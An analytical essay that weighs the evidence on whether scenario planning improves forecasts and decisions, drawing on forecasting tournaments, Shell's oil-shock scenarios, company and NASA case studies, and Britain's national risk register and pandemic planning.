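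Scenario training taught people to think of more possible futures and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for biases such as overconfidence. The team then scored everyone's forecasts on 85 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

The measure was the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the probability forecast for each outcome and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst score. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Somebody who answers 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The table shows average scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

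| When and how people forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| First week, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| First week, in a team | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Last week, alone | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Last week, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Last week, in a team | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

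Overall, scenario training beat no training (p < 0.001) and probability training beat scenario training (p = 0.026). The second result is less secure. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) looked only at the 384 people who worked alone and attempted more than 30 questions, and found the two courses equally good. Scenario training improved scores by 11 per cent and probability training by 10 per cent. The papers may differ because the largest gap between the courses in the table is among forecasters who could see other people's forecasts.

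Scenario training improved forecasts, whereas Tetlock's earlier exercise seemed to make them worse. The course's warnings may explain the difference. It cautioned forecasters against several mistakes that he had observed, including predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios and giving rival outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent. It also told them to work out the best and worst cases before giving a sensible 95 per cent range. We can't tell whether the forecasters gained from imagining more futures or from the warnings. The team merged the two courses in the second year, so it didn't compare them again.

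In the fourth year, forecasters with the merged training could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in a forecast. Forecasts based on reference classes had an average score of 0.17, where lower is better. Forecasts that mentioned wildcards and other surprises averaged 0.40, about the same as the 0.37 for forecasts with no box ticked. This doesn't prove that reference classes improved the scores, because people probably used them on easier questions.

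One tournament question shows how good forecasting habits can lead to worse scores when a rare event happens. In September 2011 forecasters were asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, in line with past frequency, and lowered their forecasts as the months passed without such a death. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on the question than untrained people working alone, averaging 1.44 against 1.31. Constant forecasts of 15 and 19 per cent would have earned about the same two scores. The trained teams may still have had the better method, since events given a 15 per cent chance should happen about one time in seven.

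### What people choose after reading scenarios

A planner may care more about what people decide than about the probabilities. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, an admiral might approve a plan that "saves six of our eight battleships" but reject the same plan if told it "loses two of our eight battleships".

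Scenario planning reduced framing bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated their own decisions. Going through an elaborate procedure may make people feel they decided well even if they didn't. The framing result doesn't have this problem, because the researchers observed it in the students' choices.

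Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, came closer to the problem of choosing a policy without probabilities. They asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, with several goals and a great deal of uncertainty, using a computer tool that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose a robust one, which performed well over the whole range of uncertainty. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

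A more robust choice isn't always a better one. Suppose a cautious fishing quota earns 60 in every future, while a larger quota earns 100 unless the stock collapses, when it earns nothing. The larger quota has higher average earnings as long as the chance of collapse is below 40 per cent. A community that could survive a year without income might sensibly choose it if collapse were very unlikely, but one that couldn't would be right to pay the worst case as much attention as the scenario group did.

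How bad a worst case seems can also depend on what people read alongside it. In two experiments reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people forecast product demand or a stock market index on the assumption that a best-case or worst-case scenario had come true. Some saw only that scenario, and others also saw the opposite one. Seeing the opposite scenario changed the forecasts, even though it was irrelevant if the first had come true. The health authority's planners might therefore ask for a different number of beds for a resistant variant depending on whether they had also read about a mild winter.

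Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, studied scenarios that computers find by searching for futures in which a policy fails. Such a search usually describes the failures with a separate limit for each input. That works badly when the inputs' effects add up, as with extra patients and absent nurses in the hospital example. Replacing the two inputs with one combined measure, the number of beds short, makes the description simpler and more accurate.

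In two experiments, Parker and colleagues found that users preferred such combined measures, but mainly when the inputs were similar in kind. Patient numbers and nurse absences, for example, can both easily be expressed as hospital beds, but a measure that combined the price of oxygen with public trust in the government would mean little. They also interviewed experts, who found traditional written scenarios easier to understand and more useful for deciding what a study should cover. The experts thought the computer-derived scenarios held more relevant information and were better for comparing trade-offs and choosing. These are opinions about usefulness, and people can prefer a tool that doesn't improve their decisions.

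### Working experts in three workshops

Phadnis and colleagues studied people who were closer to real decisions. They ran workshops for an American state transport department, a seaport and a federal transport agency, each of which was considering what to build over the next 30 years. The participants included owners of freight companies, transport executives and government planners. The organisers invited them for their knowledge and told them the agency concerned would consider their views.

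Each expert received one of three or four scenarios at random, with an even mix of employers in each group. The experts read a brochure about their scenario, watched a video and discussed what the region would need. They then divided 100 points among the proposed investments and vetoed one to three that would be wasteful in that future, using poker chips to show their votes. Afterward, the groups compared results and looked for investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none. The experts answered the same questionnaire before the workshop, after working with one scenario, and after seeing them all.

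Between the first questionnaire and the last, 55 per cent of 343 judgments about investments changed at the state transport department, and 69.5 per cent of 285 changed at the port. Average confidence hardly changed. At the port it was 0.811 before the exercise and 0.814 afterwards, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty.

The percentages are less impressive than they sound, because a judgment counted as changed if either the recommendation or the confidence behind it was different. People asked the same question several days apart often move a step on a confidence scale for no particular reason. The port used a seven-point scale and the transport department a four-point one, which may be why more judgments changed at the port. At the transport department, recommendations in favour of an investment fell only from 274 to 249. None of the workshops had a control group, so we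 don't know how many answers would have changed after a day of ordinary discussion.

The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random changes wouldn't follow the scenario. When experts at the port changed their judgment of an investment that was useful in their scenario, the new judgment was more favourable 63 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for all changed judgments. For wasteful investments, it was less favourable 69 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent overall. This evidence may be partly circular, because the researchers classified investments as useful or wasteful from the group's votes, and each expert had just cast some of those votes. But if the effect is real, an agency that shows its staff a single scenario is pushing them towards whatever that scenario favours.

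Experts who were already certain changed their judgments less often. After one scenario, 37 per cent of the port judgments made with complete certainty changed, compared with 71 per cent of all judgments. Phadnis and colleagues note that this could be an artefact, since an expert at the top of the confidence scale can't become more confident when a scenario agrees with them. It could also mean that scenarios have the least effect on the most certain experts, whose certainty most needs testing.

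At the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports. The least flexible strategy was to build specific projects. The most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure and decide later how to use it.

| Strategy | Choices before | Choices after seeing all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Build specific projects | 229 | 176 |
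| Somewhat more flexible | 53 | 54 |
| More flexible still | 43 | 81 |
| Set money aside | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 351 | 351 |

Half of the final choices were still for specific projects, perhaps because the experts thought that America's worn-out roads and bridges needed work whatever happened. The shift towards flexibility is large, but the statistical tests treated all 351 choices as independent although only 27 people made them, so the p-values understate the uncertainty. The questionnaire also described how flexible each strategy was, and the experts had spent the afternoon discussing which investments suited many futures, so some may have chosen flexible strategies because that seemed to be expected of them.

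### How a worse estimate can lead to a better choice

Tetlock's experts gave probabilities that could not all be correct, while people in the fishery and transport studies shifted towards options that work in more of the possible futures. These results are compatible because a decision often depends only on whether a probability is above or below a threshold.

General preparedness was worth its cost to the health ministry if the chance of a pandemic over ten years was above 5 per cent. Officials might put the chance at 1 per cent, then raise their estimate to 40 per cent after reading a gripping scenario. The table shows how this change would affect the ministry's average loss, in billions of pounds, for two possible values of the true chance.

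| True chance | Average loss if officials believe 1% and do nothing | Average loss if officials believe 40% and prepare |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 15 |
| 2% | 4 | 7 |

If the true chance is 10 per cent, the scenario increased the estimate's error from 9 percentage points to 30. But it moved the estimate to the right side of the threshold, which saved the ministry £5 billion on average. If the true chance is 2 per cent, the same scenario cost the ministry £3 billion. With rare shocks, officials usually can't find out which probability is correct.

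Advocates of scenarios could reply that people start out ignoring most rare shocks, so raising their probability estimates will help more often than it hurts. Ridgway's colleagues fit this description, but Tetlock's forecasters mostly don't. LeCompte reports that the forecasters tended to give rare events too high a probability, experts more so than others. This may be because Tetlock asked them about particular events. People can easily overestimate a danger that has been pointed out to them and still give no thought to one that nobody has mentioned. If so, scenarios help most when they introduce a danger for the first time, and another detailed story about a familiar one may only lead people to overestimate it.

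Inflated probabilities do more harm when precautions compete for the same money. The health authority's choice between extra oxygen and backup computers depended on whether a long computer failure was more than four times as likely as a variant wave. A workshop could reverse that choice without any new evidence if it produced a vivid story about the computer failure and a dull one about the variant wave.

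Tetlock's results suggest that a group that writes scenarios before estimating probabilities will overestimate how likely the events in them are. It would be safer to get the estimates from people who did not write the scenarios, or to have the group's members record their estimates before writing and explain any later changes.

A planner can make a good choice without estimating probabilities if one option works in every scenario and costs no more than the others. The experts who moved towards flexible funding may have reasoned this way, although a region that sets money aside has to wait longer for a new bridge.

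### Why few of these studies concern catastrophes

The break-up of Canada is the closest these experiments come to a catastrophe. The other experiments deal with profit margins, fish stocks, freight and news events. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that most questions in the tournament covered events less than a year away, and that the organisers avoided very unlikely events. That made sense for a tournament, which needs outcomes to score.

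Testing scenarios on rarer events would take a very large number of forecasting questions. If certain shocks each have a 1 per cent chance of happening, forecasters without scenarios who correctly say 1 per cent will have an average Brier score only 0.0008 better than forecasters who have read scenarios and say 3 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, a researcher would need roughly 800 independent questions, each about a different shock, and about eight of the shocks would happen. If the real chance were 1 in 1,000 and the second group said 3 in 1,000, the researcher would need nearly 8,000 questions. Waiting longer doesn't help much, since researchers needed decades to score the forecasts about borders and nuclear weapons in *Long range subjective probability*.

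Researchers in the field have also doubted the value of experiments. The management theorist Henry Mintzberg argued in the 1970s that a laboratory removes the complexity that drives an organisation's behaviour. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that any effect of a scenario exercise depends on many steps and on the particular group of people involved. They compare it to a disease with several causes, for which doctors test each treatment separately and then in combination. A researcher could likewise test the storytelling, the group discussion and the comparison of plans one at a time, and then the whole exercise.

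Choices are easier to study than forecasts because a simulation can include the catastrophe. A researcher could set the true probability of a pandemic, give some teams scenarios and others forecasts, and have them all spend a health budget over many simulated decades. The researcher would know every team's losses within an afternoon, although people spending invented money may take risks that a minister would not.

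## Whether scenario planning changes decisions in organisations

An experimenter can test whether scenarios change decisions by giving them to half the teams and comparing the results. Within a single company, no one can observe what managers would have done without the scenarios, so any claim that scenarios changed what the company did depends on a guess. The most famous claim of this kind concerns Shell and the oil shock of 1973.

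### Shell before and after the embargo

In September 1972 Pierre Wack's team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios in two groups. In the A group, oil-producing countries held back supply and prices rose sharply by the end of 1975, the year producers and oil companies were to renegotiate a price agreement. The three A scenarios differed over whether markets, governments or nobody solved the problem. In the B group the world had enough oil, and the team wrote these scenarios largely to show how much luck that would take. One of them, the "three miracles", depended on huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no war or accident that required spare capacity.

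Shell's planners were famous for leaving probabilities out, but here they used the exploration staff's estimate that each region had a 30 per cent chance of yielding the oil needed. If there were four regions, a number chosen for illustration, and their outcomes were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent.

Wack reports that, in response, Shell's top managers extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies and decided to informally warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. Managers one level down seemed to appreciate the scenarios too. But over the next few months, the planners found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were preparing for the A futures.

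For 1973 the team treated the disruption as certain and described the consequences for each part of the business. It told exploration managers to expect to lose most of their concessions, and refiners and shippers that theirs would soon be a low-growth industry. In two "phantom" scenarios, it delayed the crisis by five and fifteen years to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. The embargo came in October and, according to Wack, convinced any managers who still had doubts. He thinks the scenarios helped a decentralised company adjust quickly, but he writes more about managers' beliefs than about particular refineries or tankers that Shell decided not to build.

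Other people who worked at Shell or studied its archives dispute parts of this story. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, points out that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel, in a scenario called "Energy Crisis". A year later the official price of Gulf crude was above $11. The planners were right that a shock was coming, but a refinery that looked profitable at $6.15 might have lost money at $11.

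The accounts also differ on when Shell's planners first used the image of "the rapids", a stretch of turbulent water that the company would have to steer through. Wack places it in the 1973 scenarios. Jefferson, who joined Shell in January 1974, says that it first appeared in a report that October, a year after the embargo. Either way, the planners' warning came before the embargo, because in the January 1973 book they already expected sudden changes in the price and supply of oil before 1980.

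Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) write in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that Shell ignored its first scenarios, from around 1970, because a small group in London had produced them without involving enough top leaders. They think the later scenarios, which senior leaders saw as partly their own, had far more effect even if they were less farsighted.

The clearest decision that Jefferson traces to the scenarios lost Shell a lot of money. In 1973, after an early scenario in which coal and nuclear power displaced oil, Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a gas-cooled reactor design. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably and had sold its share back. Jimmy Davidson, a former head of planning, later recalled that the scenario work "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. This is better evidence that scenarios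 can change decisions than anything in the story of the embargo, because it includes a specific purchase and a senior manager's explanation.

### Why one success proves little

Shell's book for its scenario team's fortieth anniversary still lists the 1973 oil shock as a "scenario success" (Shell, 2013), and strategy+business credits the team with alerting managers to the 1979 price shock, the 1986 oil-price collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union as well. Andersson calls Wack's followers' promotion of the method "mythologization", and notes that the historians who wrote Shell's official history were on its payroll. Schoemaker and Phadnis, who favour scenarios, name Shell among the many organisations that did not anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall.

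If 50 companies each write a set of scenarios with a 10 per cent chance of matching the next great shock by luck, the chance that at least one set matches is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 per cent, and people will tell that company's story. Few firms used scenarios before 1974, according to *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), the European Environment Agency's review of 52 studies, so this selection effect explains less of Shell's case than it might seem to. But Shell has written scenarios for half a century, and its admirers can choose to remember the ones that matched events.

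Andersson mentions a BP study that also foresaw OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, restricting supply. A fair test would therefore compare how the two companies responded to similar warnings. Shell's experience may also be hard to copy. In *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, Balarezo and Nielsen (2017) point out that Shell put a great deal of money, staff and data into its scenarios, which took years and many rounds to have a positive effect.

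### Whether firms that use scenarios earn more

Researchers have rarely compared many firms, which would avoid relying on one company's story. Balarezo and Nielsen reviewed 137 articles on scenario planning and found only two that tested its effect on an organisation's performance. In one, Phelps and colleagues (2001) studied British water suppliers and information-technology consultancies. Firms that used scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital, which the European Environment Agency counts as a benefit. Balarezo and Nielsen call the result "tenuous at best" because the sample was small and the study didn't control for other influences. They add that some non-financial results were worse. Water is also a difficult industry for this test because a regulator limits what suppliers in England and Wales can charge.

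In the other study, researchers interviewed top managers at nine companies and found some evidence that scenario planning had helped. The managers' answers may be biased, since people who have paid for a project have a reason to believe it worked.

René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum published a stronger study in 2018. They rated companies' foresight practices in 2008 and looked at their financial results in 2015. Companies whose foresight matched their needs were 33 per cent more profitable than average, and their market value grew much faster. The 2015 profits can't have paid for the 2008 foresight, but a company that was already well run in 2008 could have had both good foresight then and good profits later. Foresight also includes more than scenario planning, such as watching for new trends and technologies.

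Comparing the profits of firms that use scenarios with those of firms that do not can mislead. Suppose scenarios have no effect on profit, and well-run firms earn a 12 per cent return while other firms earn 6 per cent. If well-run firms are more likely to use scenarios, perhaps because they can afford the staff, then firms that use scenarios will have a higher average return than firms that do not.

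| | Well-run firms | Other firms | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use scenarios | 30 | 10 | 10.5% |
| Don't use scenarios | 20 | 40 | 8% |

The scenario users earn 2.5 percentage points more, but that figure, though accurate, overstates the benefit of scenarios. Comparing profits will instead understate the benefit if firms in trouble are more likely to try scenarios. Surveys that Balarezo and Nielsen cite found that firms took up scenarios after shocks or when their markets became unpredictable.

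Profit is a particularly poor measure when the aim is to prepare for rare shocks. A company that keeps spare stock and a second supplier pays for them every year, so it should earn slightly less than its rivals until a shock comes. In a study covering seven calm years, this preparation would look like a failure.

### How people say they decide

Other researchers ask participants whether a scenario exercise changed them. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) covers 170 people from ten American organisations, although its full title refers to four companies. Before and after a series of workshops, the participants filled in a questionnaire about how they usually make decisions. Another 44 people answered it twice without doing any scenario planning. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement with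 a set of statements) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Style | Scenario group, before | Scenario group, after | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (logical and systematic) | 3.78 | 2.71 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
| Intuitive (relies on hunches) | 2.91 | 4.02 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Dependent (seeks advice) | 2.85 | 3.57 | 2.89 | 2.96 |
| Avoidant (puts decisions off) | 2.36 | 1.67 | 2.31 | 2.77 |
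| Spontaneous (decides in a hurry) | 2.54 | 1.85 | 3.01 | 2.94 |

These are very large changes for something that the questionnaire's designers regard as a habit. Bodin and colleagues welcome them as a move towards creative thinking, but some look worrying. The statements behind the "rational" score include checking sources to make sure of the facts and planning important decisions carefully. After the workshops, the average participant went from mildly agreeing with such statements to mildly disagreeing, yet a hospital manager preparing for an epidemic still needs to check facts.

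The change may not be real. Participants had just spent several sessions with facilitators who encouraged them to imagine freely, and they could easily guess which answers would please. Chermack, one of the researchers, had developed the scenario method they were testing. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and the groups differed at the start. About 41 per cent of the comparison group had worked for their organisation for more than ten years, compared with 13 per cent of the scenario participants who gave this information. The study also records no decision that anyone made differently.

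Similar surveys have produced mixed results. Balarezo and Nielsen describe a survey of 129 people in ten firms that found mild evidence that participants' thinking had changed, and another survey that found no change in participants' views.

### An idea that NASA's leaders rejected

Two cases that Chermack and colleagues summarised in 2026 come closer to actual decisions. In 2005 a new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston asked for a twenty-year strategy. The centre had usually planned around whatever destination in space the president favoured. NASA's planners picked a team of unconventional thinkers from outside the centre's leadership, who described three possible futures in which the centre might concentrate on managing programmes, on excellent flight operations, or on being an "integrator" that linked NASA with companies and foreign partners.

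Many of the leaders who rejected the outward-looking scenarios in 2006 thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and they wrote their own alternatives, built around destinations. But people at the centre kept discussing the integrator idea. Johnson created the post of chief technologist, in addition to forming its later alliances, and its staff began using the scenarios' vocabulary.

The vocabulary is the best evidence that the scenarios had influence, since people probably didn't start using those terms by chance. It is weaker evidence that the scenarios changed what Johnson Space Center did. In 2006 NASA also began paying SpaceX and another company to develop cargo spacecraft, through an office located at Johnson. After the space shuttle retired in 2011, the centre needed partners with or without the scenarios. Other NASA centres also worked with outside partners. Kennedy Space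 Center in Florida, for example, leased one of its shuttle launch pads to SpaceX in 2014.

The case has the same selection problem as Shell's. SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020, so the leaders of 2006 now look short-sighted. If commercial spaceflight had failed, their refusal would look prudent, and probably nobody would have written up the scenarios.

### Climate scenarios written for disclosure

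Wade and colleagues studied 24 large Australian companies in six sectors exposed to climate change. They found that many treated climate scenarios as a box-ticking exercise, and only some showed that the scenarios had changed their decisions. Most gave little detail about how they had built their scenarios or what they had assumed. Their temperature projections and reference data varied so much that investors would struggle to compare companies, and a company could pick whichever future made it look good.

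It is easy to see why companies might treat scenario planning as box-ticking. A disclosure rule requires a document, and a company can hire consultants to write it without involving the people who approve its mines or power stations. Chermack and colleagues report a concern that a company that relies on consultants may learn little itself.

A company can also have a good reason to change nothing. If a planned port would pay for itself in every scenario, the right decision is to build it as planned, but an outsider reading the annual report can't easily tell whether the company used the scenarios to decide or only went through the exercise for show. The company could make its annual report more informative by naming a decision and the result that would have reversed it, such as a carbon price above which it would not build the port.

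### What goes with influence

The European Environment Agency found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits that people often claim for scenarios. A team from RAND and RAND Europe did the underlying study. It included Robert Lempert, who helped to develop scenario discovery, so these doubts come from people sympathetic to scenario work. The review did find patterns in when scenarios have an effect. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, looked for similar patterns in the literature and in three workshops that Frith ran for England's National Health Service (NHS). They list eight helpful conditions:

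- uncertainty about the future
- a culture of learning
- support from leaders
- enough time
- a setting in which people feel safe to disagree
- a continuing process
- a varied group
- suitable personalities

The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Frith and Tapinos ask how scenario planning works but don't address whether it does. They want to explain changes in how managers think, which may never affect a decision. Frith also facilitated the workshops and designed them around an early version of the theory they were meant to inform.

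Scenarios seem more likely to matter when somebody has a particular decision to make. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a chemical producer, Alchemy, that used four scenarios around 2011 to test its supply chain in Asia and the Pacific. It prioritised projects that would succeed in several of them. By mid-2014 those projects had advanced smoothly, while the company was suspending projects that suited only one scenario. Planners at an American city's water utility, by contrast, handed over a varied set of scenarios, and most operational managers didn't know what to do with them. Frith and Tapinos also thought the benefits of one of the NHS workshops would be limited, partly because people had seen it as a way of providing assurance rather than of planning.

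These examples are consistent with each other, but two differences between Alchemy and the utility could explain the results equally well. A company can cancel a project more easily than a utility can change a city's water system, and projects that make sense in many conditions would tend to do better anyway.

Governments often have no single decision or decision-maker for a scenario to inform. The European Environment Agency cites divided departments, competing objectives and short-term pressures as obstacles. In one scenario project at a Dutch planning institute, researchers found three contradictory interpretations of the scenario axes, and the project went ahead without resolving them. ANZSOG's *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026), a summary of an article by De Vito and Taffoni, says that narrative scenarios may not translate directly into policy actions and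 that officials may lack time for a process that can take weeks or years.

The most common advice is to involve the people who will make the decisions. According to the European Environment Agency, their involvement matters most at the beginning and end of an exercise, and much of the benefit comes from taking part rather than reading the published result. The advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is weakened by self-selection, because leaders who spend two days at a workshop are probably more willing to change their plans than those who stay away.

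A leader's presence can also spoil the exercise. Frith and Tapinos recall one whose failure the consultants blamed on the chief executive's behaviour and her relationship with her senior managers. Balarezo and Nielsen warn that powerful participants can crowd out other views or make the results more politically acceptable. At a large American transport company, managers developed scenarios about electric trucks but hesitated to present them to its top executives. According to Schoemaker and Phadnis, one engineer feared they would "come across as fiction". Planners therefore need leaders' attention, but may get franker scenarios by letting other people write the first draft, as NASA did.

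Timing is harder to arrange for rare shocks than for ordinary decisions. The European Environment Agency summarises a report by Glenn and Gordon, based partly on surveys and interviews with planners and scholars, that lists what helps decision-makers act on early warnings. One item is "information that demonstrates unequivocally that a crisis is pending", which for most rare shocks arrives too late or not at all. Managers may also reject a scenario that presents a threat without a workable response. Planners can attach a costed proposal to each scenario, but shocks with cheap remedies will then tend to get the attention.

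People are most receptive to proposals just after a shock or a near miss, so a planner could keep some ready for then. But that is also when an organisation is most likely to want scenarios about the shock it has just had.

One reason to repeat the exercise is that people may forget it. According to Schoemaker and Phadnis, the captain of an American submarine returning to port on 7 December 1941 heard muffled explosions and guessed that somebody was "blasting the new road from Pearl Harbor to Honolulu". He might have thought of an air raid if he had played Ridgway's war game a month earlier, but he might well have forgotten the game if he had played it in 1940.

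Schoemaker and Phadnis prefer regular monitoring to occasional workshops. At the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American armed forces, fifteen experts met every quarter to assess about a hundred signals of change. The agency noticed early that companies were slowing their adoption of radio tags for tracking goods, and adjusted its plans. That trend was gradual, though, and a quarterly meeting would not have helped against a surprise attack.

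Frith and Tapinos looked for further evidence that a continuing process works better than a single exercise, and found none in the scenario literature. They suggest this may be because researchers have rarely followed an exercise for years. The satisfaction of long-term users is also poor evidence, because organisations that find scenarios useless tend to stop using them. When somebody at the water utility proposed another exercise ten years after the first, few people wanted to take part.

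An organisation with many branches could test, without waiting for a shock, whether scenarios change its decisions. Suppose the health authority has twenty hospitals and randomly picks ten to hold a scenario workshop before settling their budgets, while the other ten hold an ordinary planning day of the same length. If seven of the scenario hospitals then buy backup computers and only three of the others do, the evidence is weak, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time. With eight against two, the figure falls to about 2 per cent.

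## Government worst-case scenarios and emergency exercises

Governments rarely run trials of that kind, but they can leave better records than companies do, because a public inquiry can compel officials to hand over their papers. Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, had more than 18,000 relevant documents to draw on for its first report, *Module 1 report*. The documents show how officials chose which disasters to plan for, and what happened to the lessons from rehearsing one.

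### How Britain makes its risk register

Since 2008, Britain has published a national risk register, the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition includes 95 risks, among them heatwaves, cyberattacks and a nuclear exchange between other countries, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

Each risk belongs to a government department, which begins by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario. This is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Having such a scenario for every risk stops officials from comparing the best case of one with the worst case of another, according to the 2019 method document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

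The pandemic scenario in the 2022 assessment, which appears in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (2024), supposes that half the population falls ill and that 2.5 per cent of those people die. For a population of about 67 million, that gives

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 ≈ 840,000 deaths

The department then estimates the chance that something this bad happens at least once in the next five years. For deliberate attacks the period is two years, because attackers' plans can change quickly. It also estimates the harm under seven headings, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. Experts from inside and outside government challenge the figures, which become scores from 1 to 5. The table shows the likelihood bands and two of the impact scales from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

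| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials plot every risk on a grid by likelihood and impact. Under the 2019 method, a risk that was both likely and severe would probably need its own plan. Generic plans covered milder risks, and officials used their judgement for severe risks that were less likely. Each scenario also lists the capabilities the country would need. For the 2022 pandemic scenario, these include disease surveillance, contact tracing that can expand quickly, stockpiled medicines and local plans for managing excess deaths.

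The generic plans deal with consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. They are probably the most useful part of the system, because a hospital's backup generator works whether a storm or a cyberattack has cut the electricity. The plans can even help with a danger that nobody listed.

The grid hides large differences among the worst risks. A disaster that kills 1,001 people gets the same score for deaths as one that kills 840,000. The 2022 assessment also includes a contained outbreak of a new infectious disease, with up to 2,000 cases, a quarter of them fatal. In the 2026 grid, this kind of outbreak and a pandemic are in the same likelihood column, one row apart. Yet the 2022 pandemic scenario has nearly 1,700 times as many deaths, so anyone who divided a budget in proportion to the scores would spend far too little on pandemics.

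Scores can also change a great deal while the danger stays the same. The 2025 register gave a failure of the drinking-water supply an impact score of 1, the lowest. The 2026 register gives it 5, the highest, because further analysis found much larger effects on essential services. Departments had been planning with the lower score until officials corrected it.

### Risks with no known likelihood

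Under the 2019 rules, an accident or natural hazard generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year to enter the assessment. No clean record is long enough to show that a danger falls below this threshold, because the 3/*n* rule would require 300,000 years without the event. The method document also misstates the threshold as "0.00001%", which is 1 in 10 million.

Officials could include an attack in the assessment without giving it a probability if they had credible evidence that somebody intended and was able to carry it out, and that Britain was vulnerable. This seems a better rule for a danger like Pearl Harbor, because Ridgway's colleagues would have had to discuss Japan's aircraft carriers and the fleet's defences rather than just call the attack improbable. But officials later turn these judgements into a percentage too, so that they can plot attacks on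 the same grid as floods.

Officials could also leave out a danger if they had too little evidence to assess it, and it then went on a list for later review. This rule tends to exclude new dangers, which have the least evidence. Since 2022 the assessment has also excluded "chronic" risks, such as climate change, antibiotic resistance and the effects of artificial intelligence. The government thinks probabilities work less well for these long-term problems and studies them separately.

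For the risks that remain, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes confidence ratings and lines drawn outward from each point to show uncertainty. The 2026 register gives its pandemic scenario a 5 to 25 per cent chance over five years. But for a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918, the line should touch four of the grid's five columns, because the earlier range of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 23 a year comes to between 0.1 and 20 per cent over five years.

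Officials may have combined the probability of an ordinary pandemic with the death toll of a severe one. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his briefing put the likelihood of a pandemic at 3 per cent a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. The same sentence gave 750,000 deaths as the reasonable worst case. Two of those pandemics, in 1957 and 1968, killed far fewer people in Britain, so the worst case should have been given a much lower probability than 3 per cent a year.

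The most damaging example concerns diseases other than influenza. In 2013 the health department's expert advisers thought another outbreak the size of SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread to many countries in 2003, was likely, but said they could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. The risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 then included only the smaller outbreak, with about 200 deaths in two editions and up to 1,000 in the other. The only pandemic scenario was for influenza, with 750,000 deaths or more. Officials had no way to record an unknown likelihood or impact on the grid, and in practice they treated it as zero. COVID-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, fell between the two scenarios.

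### The influenza plan and Exercise Cygnus

Britain's only national pandemic strategy was the influenza strategy that the Department of Health published in 2011 and never updated. Like the later scenario, it assumed that half the population would have symptoms and up to 2.5 per cent of those would die. Local planners were to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as fifteen weeks. The department thought that nobody could contain a new virus, so the strategy included little about stopping one. The department also believed that other agencies could adapt the plan to a disease like SARS, an idea that people in government summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

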